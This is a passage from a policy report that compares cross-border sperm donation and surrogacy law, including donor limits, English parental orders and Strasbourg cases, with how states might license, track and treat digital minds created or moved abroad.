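Clinics exceeded the limit in all three, but obeying it would not have kept the total low. If all 14 countries had adopted Belgium's limit and every clinic had obeyed it, the donor could still have had children in 84 families. Some limits are also unclear. Swiss law allows eight children per donor but does not specify whether that means in Switzerland or worldwide, according to Swissinfo's *When sperm crosses borders, national safeguards fall short*. European Sperm Bank introduced its own worldwide limit of 75 families at the end of 2022, according to its *Information regarding the TP53 case*. By then it had been selling this donor's sperm for about 16 years. The UK allows ten families, according to Progress Educational Trust's *Sperm donor with cancer gene mutation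 sparks regulatory concerns*.

Travel made the totals harder to track. About half the children from Danish clinics had mothers who lived abroad, and many of the women treated in Belgium came from France, Germany or the Netherlands. French regulators had no record of French residents who conceived in Belgian clinics.

No regulator was counting the children either. A senior Danish official described compliance to the EBU as "a trust-based system" in which the sperm bank had to respect the limits. The bank blamed poor reporting by clinics, weak computer systems and "fertility tourism". It also had a commercial reason to sell widely. Ten straws of sperm cost just over €6,000 from a donor with no family limit, but €39,000 from a donor reserved for one family. At those prices, the bank earns more from the unlimited donor once seven families have bought ten straws each.

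The poor records also delayed warnings. A European alert reached clinics in November 2023, but one mother in Paris heard nothing until June 2025, because her Belgian clinic had lost her file when it changed computer systems. The sperm bank refused to tell a cancer researcher how many children the donor had fathered, citing his data protection rights.

Belgium is building a central register that will include donations back to 2007, and inspectors are to visit every fertility centre by early 2027. In The Brussels Times' *'Systemic failure'* (2026), the official in charge said that the six-family law was sound but the system for applying it had failed. A second case supported his view in September 2026. The Brussels Times' *Another 53 children in Belgium conceived with sperm from Danish donor* (2026) reports that a different donor with a genetic abnormality had 53 children with 39 mothers in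 Belgium. The Danish bank Cryos had supplied his sperm, which went to 24 countries.

Several Danish sperm banks face police complaints, according to *Flere sædbanker politianmeldt* (Hole, 2026). One complaint has led to questions in Norway about 81 donors. *Sædbank-skandalen* (Hole, 2026) reports that Norwegian health officials do not know whether clinics there used any of these donors.

EU law will soon improve donor records. Regulation 2024/1938 on substances of human origin covers blood, tissues and cells, including sperm, eggs and embryos. It entered into force in August 2024, but most of it applies only from 7 August 2027, when it replaces older directives. It sets common standards for testing donors, tracing samples and authorising the organisations that handle them, but each country still decides ethical questions such as whether to allow egg donation. The EBU reports that sperm banks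 will have to keep registers to check that they respect national limits, but no rule will cap a donor's total across borders. ESHRE proposed an EU limit of 50 families per donor in November 2025. It has since called for a European donor register, according to B.T.'s *Europæisk organisation anbefaler fælles grænse for børn per donor* (2026).

Authorities that licensed digital minds could easily repeat this mistake. If 14 countries each allowed a developer to run 1,000 copies of the same mind, the developer could run 14,000, and no authority would know the total unless the countries shared their records.

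### Brokers and advertisers

A broker who matches people may never handle an embryo, so licensing the storage or export of gametes does not regulate that work. Some countries use criminal law instead. As Jackson and colleagues explain, the UK punishes professionals who take part in commercial surrogacy but exempts surrogates and intended parents, while Australian law makes commercial surrogacy a crime for everyone involved.

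Under the Surrogacy Arrangements Act 1985, anyone who negotiates a surrogacy arrangement in the UK for profit can go to prison for up to three months. Non-profit organisations may help surrogates and intended parents find each other, and may recover their own costs. The Act also bans advertisements by or for surrogates, and a newspaper's publisher and editor can be guilty as well as the person who placed the advertisement.

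The prospect of taking a parent away from a baby has deterred Australian prosecutors. Punishing brokers avoids this problem, but the British offence covers brokering only in the UK, so an agency in Tbilisi that answers a British couple's email commits no British crime.

A government that tries to suppress information about foreign services may again conflict with European law. In the Blood case, the Court of Appeal discussed a 1991 dispute about Irish student groups that published contact details for British abortion clinics. The European Court of Justice held that the rules on services did not protect the students, because they were not publishing the information as an economic activity. The court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, thought that a ban on such information restricted cross-border services, but that a state could justify the ban on moral grounds. A foreign clinic that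 paid for its own advertisements would have had a stronger claim than the students.

Licensing rules for creating digital minds could include a similar offence for consultants and cloud resellers who arrange unlicensed work abroad. It would probably achieve less than in surrogacy, because a developer able to build a digital mind can rent computing power without an intermediary.

### What a digital mind would need

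No known supplier control was written for digital minds. Existing controls mainly aim to keep advanced AI away from military rivals and criminals, so applying them to a creation licence requires argument.

To run a digital mind, a developer would need the model's weights and a data centre with chips, either its own or rented from a cloud provider. The supply of chips is even more concentrated than the supply of donor sperm. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips used to train advanced AI. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the best ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A few American firms own much of the world's cloud capacity.

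Sastry, Heim and colleagues, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), argue that this concentration makes compute unusually suitable for regulation. Officials can count chips and suppliers can withhold them, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. But concentration gives this power to only a few governments. The United States could require buyers of its chips to respect a creation licence, while Australia could not. Denmark hosts Europe's main sperm exporters but still lost count of the resulting children, so even the United States would need to track where its chips went and what they ran.

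The table gives the latest reported position of each control; the American rules in particular change often.

| Control | Latest reported legal position |
|---|---|
| Export licences for chips | In force in the United States since October 2022 for sales of advanced chips to China. Officials have considered sales of one powerful chip, Nvidia's H200, case by case since January 2026. |
| Chip location checks | A US bill introduced in May 2025 would require them on exported chips. It is not known to have become law. |
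| Data centre reporting | In force in the EU, where centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy use. |
| Customer checks by cloud providers | The US Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024. No final rule is known. |
| Limits on remote access | The US House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026. It is not known to have become law. |
| Export licences for weights | A US rule of January 2025 covered the most powerful unpublished models. The government said in May 2025 that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. |

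An export licence depends on who will receive the chips, where and for what purpose. Officials could also ask whether the buyer plans to create digital minds, but chips last for years. A buyer who truthfully says no in 2026 might use the same chips to create them in 2028.

Cloud providers deal with customers while the work is under way. The American proposal of 2024 would require them to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any who trained large models capable of aiding cyberattacks. A provider knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but it usually does not inspect the customer's programs, and most customers would object if it did. It could therefore report a large training run more easily than a program that might be a mind.

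Export law traditionally covers shipments, so foreign companies that rent chips remotely have generally not needed an export licence. The House bill would let the Commerce Department require one for remote access. Commerce warned in May 2025 that existing rules may already cover renting out chips to train models for Chinese weapons or military intelligence.

The House bill would restrict foreigners who use chips subject to American export law. A creation licence would have to restrict a country's own residents who use machines abroad, and it could not bind a foreign cloud company that did no business in the country.

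Location checks would use a signal's travel time to limit how far away a chip could be. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which replies with a code that no other chip can produce. A signal can travel at most about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Checks from several servers can narrow down the location. They could show that a chip sold for use in Norway was now in another part of the world, but not what program it was running.

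Model weights are the hardest item to control through suppliers, because a file is far easier to move between countries than a rack of chips. Even if the American rule of January 2025 had stayed in force, it would not have covered weights that developers had published.

### Training and running a trillion-parameter model

Supplier controls can restrict training a model more easily than running it. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, is an open-weight model, meaning that people can download its weights. It has about 1.05 trillion weights (also called parameters) but uses only 49 billion of them to process each token, or fragment of text. This report uses it only as an example of size and does not claim that it is a mind.

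At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 1.05 terabytes. A single server can hold eight Nvidia H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, for a total of 1.128 terabytes. That is enough for the weights and leaves about 78 gigabytes for the text the model is working on.

A common rule of thumb for training is six operations per active parameter for every token of training text. On an assumed 20 trillion tokens, this gives:

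*6 × 49 billion × 20 trillion ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ operations*

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated speed, the eight chips that can run the model would need 58 years to train it. Training it in about 12 weeks would require roughly 2,000 chips.

| | Training the model | Running it on one server |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | About 2,000 | 8 |
| Rent, assuming $3 per chip per hour | About $12 million in total | $576 a day |
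| Power | About 2.5 megawatts | About 10 kilowatts |

A cloud provider will almost certainly notice a customer who rents 2,000 chips for three months, and a European data centre built for the job would be large enough that it must report its energy use. But a customer with eight chips looks like many other businesses. Training also has to happen only once, so after the developer publishes the weights, control over large training runs gives a regulator no further power over people who download them.

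A law with a high compute threshold might not cover even the training run. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties, if training took more than 10²⁵ operations. On the assumptions above, this model would stay below that threshold unless its developer trained it on more than 34 trillion tokens.

The number of minds on those eight chips would depend on how one counts. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, points out that one model on one group of chips might converse as a hundred different virtual friends. He counts each friend separately because each has its own relationship with a user. He also counts systems that merely appear to have traits such as stable goals, a personality and general intelligence, so his count would include some that do not merit moral consideration.

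Under that definition, Shiller estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s. He expects demand to limit their number more than compute does. If so, a government that tried to prevent digital minds by rationing chips would have to cut supply severely, which would disrupt hospitals and banks that use AI for other things.

He expects most digital minds to run on servers, which is more encouraging for regulators. If one eight-chip server can host a hundred of them, a company that wanted 100,000 would need 1,000 servers, or 8,000 chips, four times as many as the training run. Providers could notice a business of that size. They would be much less likely to notice a student or a small laboratory with one server, unless a law made them ask every customer what the machines were for.

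### Compute as a stand-in for sentience

The main objection to using compute in a creation licence is that it does not measure sentience, the capacity to feel. Weather forecasting can take enormous computing power without raising concerns about suffering. A bee has only about a million neurons and may feel something. Many theories of consciousness concern how a system is organised, for example whether it makes information available to all its parts at once, and a small program might have that organisation while a large one lacks it. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so more of these models would fall below a fixed threshold each year.

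One reply is that a threshold only has to decide which developers a regulator looks at. Heim and Koessler, in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), defend thresholds as a first filter for AI risks, since a developer can estimate the compute before training starts and regulators can examine the model more closely afterwards. This works less well for sentience because evaluators have no accepted test for whether a model feels pain, whereas they can test, if imperfectly, whether it helps people write malicious software.

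A threshold for large models could exempt a simple system that can do little except suffer, and an authority that wants to prevent suffering should worry about that system too. Supporters of thresholds could also argue that the minds people worry about most will probably need large models, particularly if those minds have general intelligence and lasting goals. That may be true, but the threshold could still miss simpler systems that suffer.

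The fourteen-day limit for embryos is a better defence of a compute threshold, because it is also a proxy that inspectors can check. But an embryo of that age has no nervous system, so the limit leaves a wide margin of safety. Nobody knows whether a threshold of 10²⁵ operations is far too low or far too high for digital minds. A regulator could still use compute to decide which projects must register, but it would need other evidence before exempting a project below the threshold from licensing.

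## Legal parenthood for children born in breach of home law

Even if clinics, sperm banks and brokers at home all refuse to help, some couples will still return from abroad with a baby. The only decision left for the home state is whether to recognise them as the child's legal parents.

When a couple use a surrogate abroad because their home state bans surrogacy, or allows it only without payment, the state decides whether they are the legal parents only after the child is born. If an English couple use a surrogate in Ukraine, for example, Ukraine puts their names on the birth certificate and does not treat the baby as Ukrainian, but English law still regards the surrogate as the mother. The couple must therefore ask their own government for permission to bring the child in and then for legal parenthood. A refusal harms the child, who has broken no law, as well as the couple. The child may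 have no passport, no automatic right to inherit from the people raising it, and nobody with the legal power to agree to an operation.

### Why couples do not believe the threat

If a government announces that it will never recognise parents who used a surrogate abroad, we can assess whether a couple should believe it by working backwards from the last decision. The values below are invented, and higher is better. The state's total combines how well its policy does with the weight it gives to harm to the child.

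| What happens | Couple | State: policy | State: child's welfare | State: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Couple stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Couple go, state recognises them | +10 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Couple go, state refuses | −20 | −1 | −10 | −11 |

Once the child exists, the first row of the table is no longer available. The state's payoff is −4 if it recognises the couple as the legal parents and −11 if it refuses, so it recognises them. The couple can work this out before they leave, and they go because their payoff is 10 if they go and 0 if they stay. The state ends up with −4, although it would have had 0 if the couple had believed its threat to refuse recognition. A government asked to recognise a digital mind created abroad without a licence would also be deciding after the mind existed.

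Couples are rarely certain of the outcome. If they put the chance of refusal at *p*, going abroad is worth 10(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 10 − 30*p*. On these numbers they stay at home only if they think the chance of refusal is more than one in three.

Refusing recognition can still make sense if it deters enough other couples to be worth more than 7 points to the state. The state might also refuse if another family were ready to adopt the baby. The harm to the child might then be −2 instead of −10, and refusing (−3) would score higher than recognising (−4). English judges have had to decide whether deterrence may count at all, and Italian judges once had a baby removed.

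### Payments and parental orders in England

An English court can make a parental order only if it is satisfied that the intended parents paid nothing beyond reasonable expenses, "unless authorised by the court". Courts have decided almost every commercial surrogacy case from abroad under that exception.

*Re X & Y (Foreign Surrogacy)* (Hedley, 2008), a High Court case, concerned twins whom a married Ukrainian woman had carried for a British couple, using donor eggs and the husband's sperm. The couple paid her €235 a month during the pregnancy and €25,000 for the birth, which was legal in Ukraine. She planned to put some of the money towards a flat, so it could not all count as expenses. English law treated the surrogate and her husband as the legal parents, while Ukrainian law treated the British couple as the parents. The twins had neither British nor Ukrainian nationality and were, in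 Hedley's words, "marooned stateless and parentless". The couple could not stay in Ukraine because they had only temporary visas, and they could not take the twins home. The immigration authorities eventually let the twins into Britain, outside the normal rules, after DNA tests showed that the British husband was their father.

Hedley asked whether the payments were out of proportion to reasonable expenses, whether the couple had dealt with the surrogate in good faith and without "moral taint", and whether they had tried to defraud the authorities. He was satisfied on all three points and authorised the payments, but he called the process "most uncomfortable". He wrote that by the time such a case reaches court, it is almost impossible to imagine one in which refusal would not gravely harm the child's welfare. A state that wanted to uphold its policy would have to act earlier, and he thought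 the border was its last opportunity.

In 2008 the child's welfare was the court's "first" consideration, meaning it outweighed any other single factor but not necessarily all the others combined. Regulations that took effect in April 2010 made it "paramount". Later that year Hedley decided that a court could now withhold an order only in the "clearest case of the abuse of public policy". Judges repeated that phrase for the next fifteen years and kept authorising payments. Progress Educational Trust's *UK High Court grants parental orders in Indian surrogacy case* describes a judge in 2011 who was "particularly struck" by Hedley's remark about the child's welfare and thought it still applied. Solicitors Journal's *A cautionary tale for intended parents embarking on a surrogacy arrangement* covers a couple who knowingly took the risk of arranging a surrogacy in a country that prohibits it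 for same-sex couples. The judge, Lucy Theis, had been the barrister for the couple in Hedley's case. She disapproved of this couple's behaviour but accepted "not without some hesitation" that they had acted in good faith, and she approved the payments.

The law firm DMH Stallard claims that no court has ever refused an order over the amount paid, and this is well supported. The High Court judgment *A & B v C & D* (Williams, 2026) states that there has not been "a single case" in which the court withheld authorisation, and notes that the Supreme Court and the Law Commission have said the same. However, this record covers only people who applied, and couples with the most embarrassing payments may have stayed away from court.

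Judges do strictly enforce other conditions. In 2016 Theis could not make a parental order for twins who lived with their genetic parents, because the surrogate and her husband refused consent, even though they did not want to raise the children themselves. The consent rule gives the individual surrogate a veto, which a judge cannot override for the child's benefit. A judge can waive the payment rule, which protects women in general, because the same sentence that creates the rule allows it.

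### A judge rules out public policy

Williams made parental orders in nine cases and published his judgment because he disagreed with how other judges reasoned about payments. He first had to decide whether authorising a payment is a decision in which the child's welfare is paramount, or a preliminary step in which welfare is one important factor among several. He was at first inclined to treat it as a preliminary step, but accepted that welfare must be paramount after the lawyers pointed out that refusing to authorise a payment prevents a parental order even when the child needs one.

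Following a House of Lords decision of 1969, Williams took "paramount" to mean that the child's welfare determines the outcome, not merely that it outweighs other considerations. The policy against commercial surrogacy exists largely to protect other women and other children, so he concluded that "pure" public policy has no place in the decision. A judge who refused an order because of it would make a legal error, however shocking the case. He called the courts' continuing references to public policy "something of a fig-leaf".

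In the table's terms, a judge may not add points for deterring future couples, and deterrence was the main reason a state might have had to carry out its threat.

The parents' conduct can still count against them if it bears on this child's welfare. People who lie to officials, exploit the surrogate or leave a baby stranded abroad may turn out to be unsuitable parents. A very large payment cannot count against them on its own, but it might show that the surrogate did not consent freely. Williams expects careful parents to get an order at the first hearing in many cases. If the parents were careless, the court may make the child a party to the case and demand more evidence. Judges can carry out a threat to hold a longer and more searching hearing.

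His ruling may not last, since it is one High Court judge's view and he acknowledged that colleagues had taken a different approach. He also never had to apply his reasoning to a bad case, because all nine families had researched their arrangements and paid the usual rates. Parliament could reverse the result by changing the regulations, and he suggested wording for the change. But his account fits the record better than the "clearest case" formula does, because no case in sixteen years has met that standard.

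### The European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg hears complaints against the 46 member states of the Council of Europe. Most surrogacy complaints rely on the right to respect for private and family life.

*Mennesson v France* (2014) concerned a French couple who had twins through a surrogate in California, using the husband's sperm and a donor's egg. A Californian court had declared the couple the parents, but French courts refused to enter this in the civil register because French law treats surrogacy contracts as void. The Strasbourg court found no breach of the family's right to family life, since they were living together in France much as other families do. It did find a breach of the twins' right to private life, because legal parentage is part of a child's identity and France had left them no way to establish it, even with their genetic father.

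States bound by the decision must therefore allow a child to have a legal tie with their genetic father. They may still ban surrogacy. The judges accepted that France could want to discourage its citizens from going abroad for it, but objected to a method that harmed the children.

In *Paradiso and Campanelli v Italy* (2017), by contrast, the Strasbourg court ruled for the state. An Italian couple paid a Russian company €49,000 and came home from Moscow with a baby boy and a Russian birth certificate that named them as his parents. They believed the clinic had used the husband's sperm, but a DNA test showed neither was related to the child. The Italian authorities took him away when he was about eight months old, and another family later adopted him. A first panel of judges ruled against Italy in 2015, but the court's Grand Chamber reversed this by eleven votes to six.

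The majority held that the couple had no legally recognized family life with the boy because they had no genetic link to him, had spent only a short time with him and had uncertain legal ties to him. Removing him did interfere with the couple's private life, but Italy could justify this by the need to enforce its rules on adoption and surrogacy. The boy was not a party to the case, so the court did not rule on his own rights. The judgment allows a state to carry out its threat when there is no genetic link and officials act quickly, but it does not establish that a state could do the same to a five-year-old.

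France's highest civil court then asked the Strasbourg court about Sylvie Mennesson, who had no genetic link to the twins. The Strasbourg court replied in April 2019 with a non-binding advisory opinion. The court said that a country that already recognises the child's tie with the genetic father must also offer a way to recognise the intended mother named on the foreign birth certificate. Adoption is an acceptable alternative to registration if it is quick and effective and the national court can consider the child's interests. In October 2019, when the twins were almost nineteen, the French court upheld the entry of both parents in the register.

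A later case from Denmark is closer to the English rule on payments. Danish law prohibited an adoption if anyone had paid for the consent to it, so the authorities refused to let a woman adopt twins whom a paid Ukrainian surrogate had carried for her and her husband. In *K.K. and Others v Denmark* (2022), the Strasbourg court held by four votes to three that the refusal violated the twins' right to private life. For now, a state that refuses an adoption to penalize an illegal payment is likely to lose, although the narrow vote suggests that the question is not closed.

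### Children left without a country

Baby Manji was born to a surrogate in India in 2008, after her Japanese intended parents had divorced. Her genetic father wanted her, but his former wife did not, the egg donor was anonymous and the surrogate had completed her part. Indian rules stopped a single man from adopting a girl, and without a recognised mother Manji could not get an ordinary passport from either country. Her grandmother flew to India to look after her while the case went to the Supreme Court. India eventually issued a certificate of identity, Japan granted a visa on humanitarian grounds, and Manji left about three months after her birth. She was stranded because the two countries' rules on parenthood and citizenship left a gap, not because either country meant to punish her father.

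In *Re Z (Unlawful Foreign Surrogacy)*, McFarlane (2025), then the most senior family judge in England, describes two children born in Northern Cyprus who waited four years for their legal parenthood to be settled. Two women living in the UK, both well past childbearing age, paid about £120,000 to a clinic that they thought was in the south of the island. It was in the north, where McFarlane understood surrogacy to be unlawful. The clinic used anonymous egg and sperm donors and placed the embryos in two surrogates from Ukraine, who gave birth by caesarean on the same day.

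The children acquired neither Northern Cypriot nor Ukrainian nationality at birth. At the clinic's suggestion, one of the women had signed a form in a language she could not read, and she later found that it registered her as the mother of both children. For a time people encouraged the couple to claim that she had given birth to the babies in her mid-sixties. They refused, which left them with false papers and no proof of the surrogacy. The Home Office would not let the children into the UK until an immigration tribunal ruled in the family's favour.

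The couple could not apply for a parental order because neither was related to the children. When they applied to adopt instead, the two four-year-olds were still stateless and nobody anywhere had parental responsibility for them. McFarlane thought the project had been deeply unwise, and noted that one applicant would be over 80 when the children were in their early teens. He made the adoption orders anyway because the children were thriving and had no other family. Like the boy in *Paradiso*, they had no genetic link to the adults, but by this time their home was with the couple.

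The Home Office held out much longer than a family court would have because it applies a different test. In immigration decisions, a child's welfare is "a primary consideration", which other public interests can outweigh. A state can therefore carry out a threat of delay at the border, as Hedley had seen in 2008. But the delay harmed the children as well as the adults.

McFarlane ended by warning others that courts might refuse an order in future and leave a child "permanently State-less and legally parent-less". The government had told him that it might oppose adoption in a similar future case, even if adoption was the only realistic option. By Williams's reasoning, a court could not refuse an order on public policy grounds, because the child's welfare is paramount in adoption too. Williams quotes a Court of Appeal judge who said that a minister would have to persuade Parliament to change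 the law if he or she wanted immigration policy to count for more in adoption cases.

The government soon had a chance to act on its warning. UK Human Rights Blog's *Family Court issues repeat warning in anonymous surrogate case* (2025) reports that Theis was troubled by an arrangement in which the clinic had stopped answering questions about the surrogate. She invited the Home Secretary to intervene. The Home Secretary declined on 26 September 2025, seven months after McFarlane's judgment. There may have been good reasons in that case, but couples who watch what the government does will have noticed the refusal.

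Michael Hellner, who chaired a Hague working group on parenthood and surrogacy until governments let the project lapse, says the risk of statelessness is rising. Avvenire's *L'aumento del ricorso all'utero in affitto e il rischio dei bambini apolidi* (2026) repeats his remark from the Guardian but gives no count of stateless children. Statelessness is less likely where the destination country grants citizenship at birth, as the United States does.

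### Italy's adoption route and the Dutch bill

Italy accepts the genetic father as a parent but makes his partner adopt the child. In December 2022 its highest court confirmed that registrars may not copy a foreign birth certificate that names a second intended parent. The partner must apply for "adoption in special cases", and a judge considers the child's interests. This lets Italy avoid endorsing the surrogacy contract and still broadly meet the terms of Strasbourg's 2019 opinion, provided the courts act quickly.

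Until the adoption goes through, the child has one legal parent. If that parent dies or the couple separate, the other adult is in a weak legal position. An Italian citizen who applies to adopt may also be admitting to a crime under the 2024 law on surrogacy abroad. Some couples will probably leave the child with one legal parent, much as some Australian parents already avoid the family court.

The Dutch government wants to change when legal parenthood is decided. Under the present law the surrogate is the legal mother, and transferring parenthood can take up to two years, according to Leiden University's *New legislation is crucial for surrogacy* (2024). EenVandaag's *Draagmoederschap beter geregeld met nieuwe wet* puts the average at nine months. Until the transfer, the intended parents cannot make medical decisions for the baby and need the surrogate's signature to take it on holiday.

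The government defended the Child, Surrogacy and Parentage Act (bill 36 390, title translated) in *Nota naar aanleiding van het verslag* (2025), its reply to questions from the Tweede Kamer, the lower house. Metro's *Rob Jetten en Nicolás Keenan verwachten een kind* (2026) reports that both houses still have to vote on it before it can become law. The bill would let a judge decide before the pregnancy whether the intended parents will be the legal parents from birth. They and the surrogate would first have to attend information sessions and counselling, and records of the child's origins would have to be preserved.

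This avoids the problem in the table. A judge who refuses approval before conception harms no existing child, so couples have reason to take the possibility of refusal seriously. However, it works only for couples who seek approval first.

The bill is more generous, and more controversial, on surrogacy abroad. Britta van Beers, a law professor at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, told EenVandaag that couples who met certain conditions could pay for a surrogate in another country and then go to the town hall instead of a Dutch court. She thinks the bill makes going abroad much more attractive, although the government hopes that better rules at home will keep people in the Netherlands. The Dutch campaign group NPV adds in *The proposed surrogacy law undermines the rights of mothers and children* that some foreign birth certificates list no mother, and it fears that mother and child would never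 be able to find each other.

In answers to members of the Tweede Kamer in May 2026, the government conceded that the bill could not rule out abuses, but said that leaving the law unchanged would not either. That is true, but it does not answer Van Beers's complaint that one part of the bill might expose more people to abuses. Researchers partly agree with her. Leiden University (2024) reported that its own study found a need for more regulation, but criticised the bill for giving too little weight to the risks for surrogates, children and intended parents. University of Amsterdam's *From research to legislation* (2026) reports that an expert panel told legislators to reconsider the rules for surrogacy abroad. Couples should not face less scrutiny for hiring a stranger abroad than for asking a friend in the Netherlands.

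### Does recognition reward evasion?

Opponents of surrogacy think that courts focus on the child in each case and overlook the effect of their decisions on later ones. In their view, other couples learn from every order that they can break the rule and still become legal parents. A large share of British surrogacy births take place abroad, which is consistent with this view, but a shortage of surrogates in Britain could also explain it, and no study has separated the two explanations.

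Critics also say that recognition harms the surrogate, because it ends her legal motherhood, sometimes without anyone speaking to her. The law requires her consent to guard against this, but a court can dispense with it if she cannot be found. In the Cyprus case, McFarlane knew only the two surrogates' first names because the clinic refused to give any information, and he dispensed with their consent to the adoption. A clinic can therefore make the process easier for its customers by hiding its surrogates. Theis tried to close this gap in *B and C v D and H* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025), warning that if a couple knowingly choose an anonymous surrogate, a court may have to consider whether it can really treat her as someone who "cannot be found".

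Avvenire, an Italian Catholic newspaper, accepts that children need secure legal parents but opposes providing this security through any international system that would make surrogacy respectable. It argues that a registrar or judge can correct a child's statelessness, but nobody can undo the treatment of women as incubators and children as goods.

Refusing recognition does nothing for the woman who has already given birth. If an English court turned the couple down, she would remain the legal mother of a child whom she never meant to raise and who may live 2,000 kilometres away. Refusal could help other women, but only by deterring other couples, who would first have to see courts refuse recognition in some children's cases. Critics who accept that consequence for the children should say so. Most critics, including Avvenire, do not call for refusal.

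### Separating the child's status from the adults' penalty

Many lawyers and officials settle on a compromise that recognises the child's parents but penalises the adults in some other way. Italy combines adoption with a criminal offence, and the Australian Law Reform Commission wants civil penalties that don't affect the child's citizenship or parentage. The Strasbourg cases support this approach, because the judges objected to how France and Denmark treated the children but left governments free to discourage the adults.

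The separation is never complete, because legal parenthood is also what the adults wanted. A state could try to deny them this by giving them day-to-day responsibility for the child without making them parents, as English law can through orders such as special guardianship. McFarlane rejected such orders in the Cyprus case because they would not give the children lifelong certainty, and Williams describes them as generally accepted to be inadequate. So the couple in the table get their +10, and a penalty deters them only if its expected size exceeds that.

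Some adults face consequences outside the courts. Avvenire reports that Jens Spahn, who led the Christian Democrats in the German parliament, had to resign in 2026 after revealing that he and his partner had used an American surrogate. This damaged his career without affecting the child's legal position, but few intended parents have careers that depend on voters.

A fine is the more common penalty. A court could reduce the harm to the child by letting the parents pay in instalments or by basing the fine on their income.

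A parental order application contains the contract, the payments and the dates, which is all the evidence a regulator would need to fine the couple. Some parents will not apply if the court passes this evidence on, but if the court keeps it confidential, the regulator has to prove the case using bank records and information from foreign clinics. Australia's proposed duty to register before entering an arrangement would ease this problem. The offence would then be failing to register, which officials could establish from the date of birth and their own files without opening the family's application.

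## Digital minds that cross borders after they are created

A child born to a surrogate abroad usually comes home once, with papers that officials can check. A digital mind could enter a country as a file while still running in the country it came from. It could also move to a country that protects it less, or stay abroad while its developer sells its work at home. No state appears to have dealt with any of these cases, so most of what follows is argument. Legislators wrote the closest existing laws out of concern for AI safety, animal welfare or legal personhood.

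### What has to move

Mistral Large 4, the open-weight model that served earlier as an example of size, has about 1.05 terabytes of weights. Many data centres have connections of 10 gigabits a second or faster. A byte is eight bits, so sending the file takes:

*1.05 terabytes × 8 = 8.4 terabits*

*8.4 terabits ÷ 10 gigabits per second = 840 seconds = 14 minutes*

Over a one-gigabit office connection, it would take 2 hours and 20 minutes.

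The weights alone may not be the individual, though, because they are the same in every conversation the model has. Conversations differ in their running state, the data the chips build up as the model works. Many AI products also keep a memory, usually notes on earlier conversations that the software shows the model at the start of a new one. If Shiller is right to count each of a hundred virtual friends separately, an individual consists of the weights plus its own running state and memory. Restarting the weights without these would produce a mind with the same character and skills but no memory of the original's life.

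The running state is much smaller than the weights. In the earlier example, the eight-chip server had 78 gigabytes left for running states. If a hundred conversations share that space, each takes up 0.78 gigabytes, which the 10-gigabit connection could send in 0.6 seconds.

The sender may not need to transmit even that, because a model can often rebuild its running state by rereading the conversation. Where storing the full state is too expensive, Bostrom and Shulman recommend keeping enough information to recreate it, such as the user's inputs and the numbers that fixed the program's random choices. The text of a 100,000-word conversation takes up less than a megabyte, so if someone in the receiving country already has the weights, the sender could email everything else needed to recreate the individual.

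People disagree about whether a digital mind survives a move across a border. Bostrom and Shulman think that moving from one computer to another can satisfy a mind's interest in survival, and that the move need not be wrong if the mind consents. Someone who thinks a mind must stay on the same physical system to survive would say that the move ends one mind and creates another. If the sender leaves the original running, two minds will have the same memories and an equal claim to be the licensed mind. A creation licence would therefore have to specify whether it covers a set of weights or one running copy.

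### An unlicensed mind arrives

Suppose the home state refuses a developer a licence, and the developer creates the mind abroad, then loads it onto a server at home. The authority finds out from an employee, or perhaps from a cloud provider's customer checks. It has four main options.

| Response | What happens to the mind | What the next creator learns |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise it and punish the creator | It keeps running, with legal protection | Going abroad pays if the creator keeps more than the penalty takes |
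| Refuse entry | It stays abroad, with whatever protection it has there | The mind cannot be used at home but can still earn money elsewhere |
| Pause it | It stops, and can resume if someone saved its running state | The mind earns nothing at home during the pause |
| Delete it | It ends, unless another copy has the same memories | It is wise to keep a backup abroad |

Combining recognition with punishment should work better against companies than against parents. Intended parents want legal parenthood, which recognition gives them, while a company usually wants the mind's work. The state could recognise the mind, appoint a trustee to look after it and spend the mind's earnings on its electricity. The company would then lose its investment even before it paid a fine.

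This would not deter a creator who wanted the mind to exist, or one who wanted it to vote. For the latter case, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, so there is less to gain from making them.

The objection is that the copies would suffer for their creator's offence. In 1972 the US Supreme Court struck down a Louisiana rule that put some children born outside marriage last in line for compensation when their father died at work. The court held that penalising children to express disapproval of their parents was unjust. Bostrom and Shulman answer this kind of objection by arguing that beings with equal moral status need not be treated equally in every respect. Their answer is fairly convincing for votes, since 100,000 copies that agree about everything could decide an election, but it would be much less convincing as a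 reason to deny the copies protection from cruelty.

Refusing entry is easier to justify for a digital mind than for a baby. If the original is running abroad in good conditions, officials can stop the new copy before anyone starts it, and no mind is worse off. The state can therefore carry out a threat to refuse entry, which it can rarely do with children. But if the original is suffering abroad, refusing entry leaves it there, and some supporters of a licence would want the state to admit the mind for the same reason it admits refugees.

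Deletion is the only irreversible response, and it may barely affect the creator. If the copy on the home server has memories that no other copy has, deleting it destroys an individual, but a company with a backup of the weights can quickly start another. Bostrom and Shulman also point out that minds made to sacrifice themselves for a shared goal would not fear individual punishment, so the law might have to act against that goal or against whoever created the minds.

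### Pausing a mind

Children keep growing while officials dispute their legal status, and the two children from Northern Cyprus were four before a court settled who their legal parents were. Software could save a digital mind's running state, stop the mind during such a dispute, and later restart it from the same point. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time depends on the speed of computation, which implies that a stopped mind would not experience the wait, whether it lasted a day or ten years.

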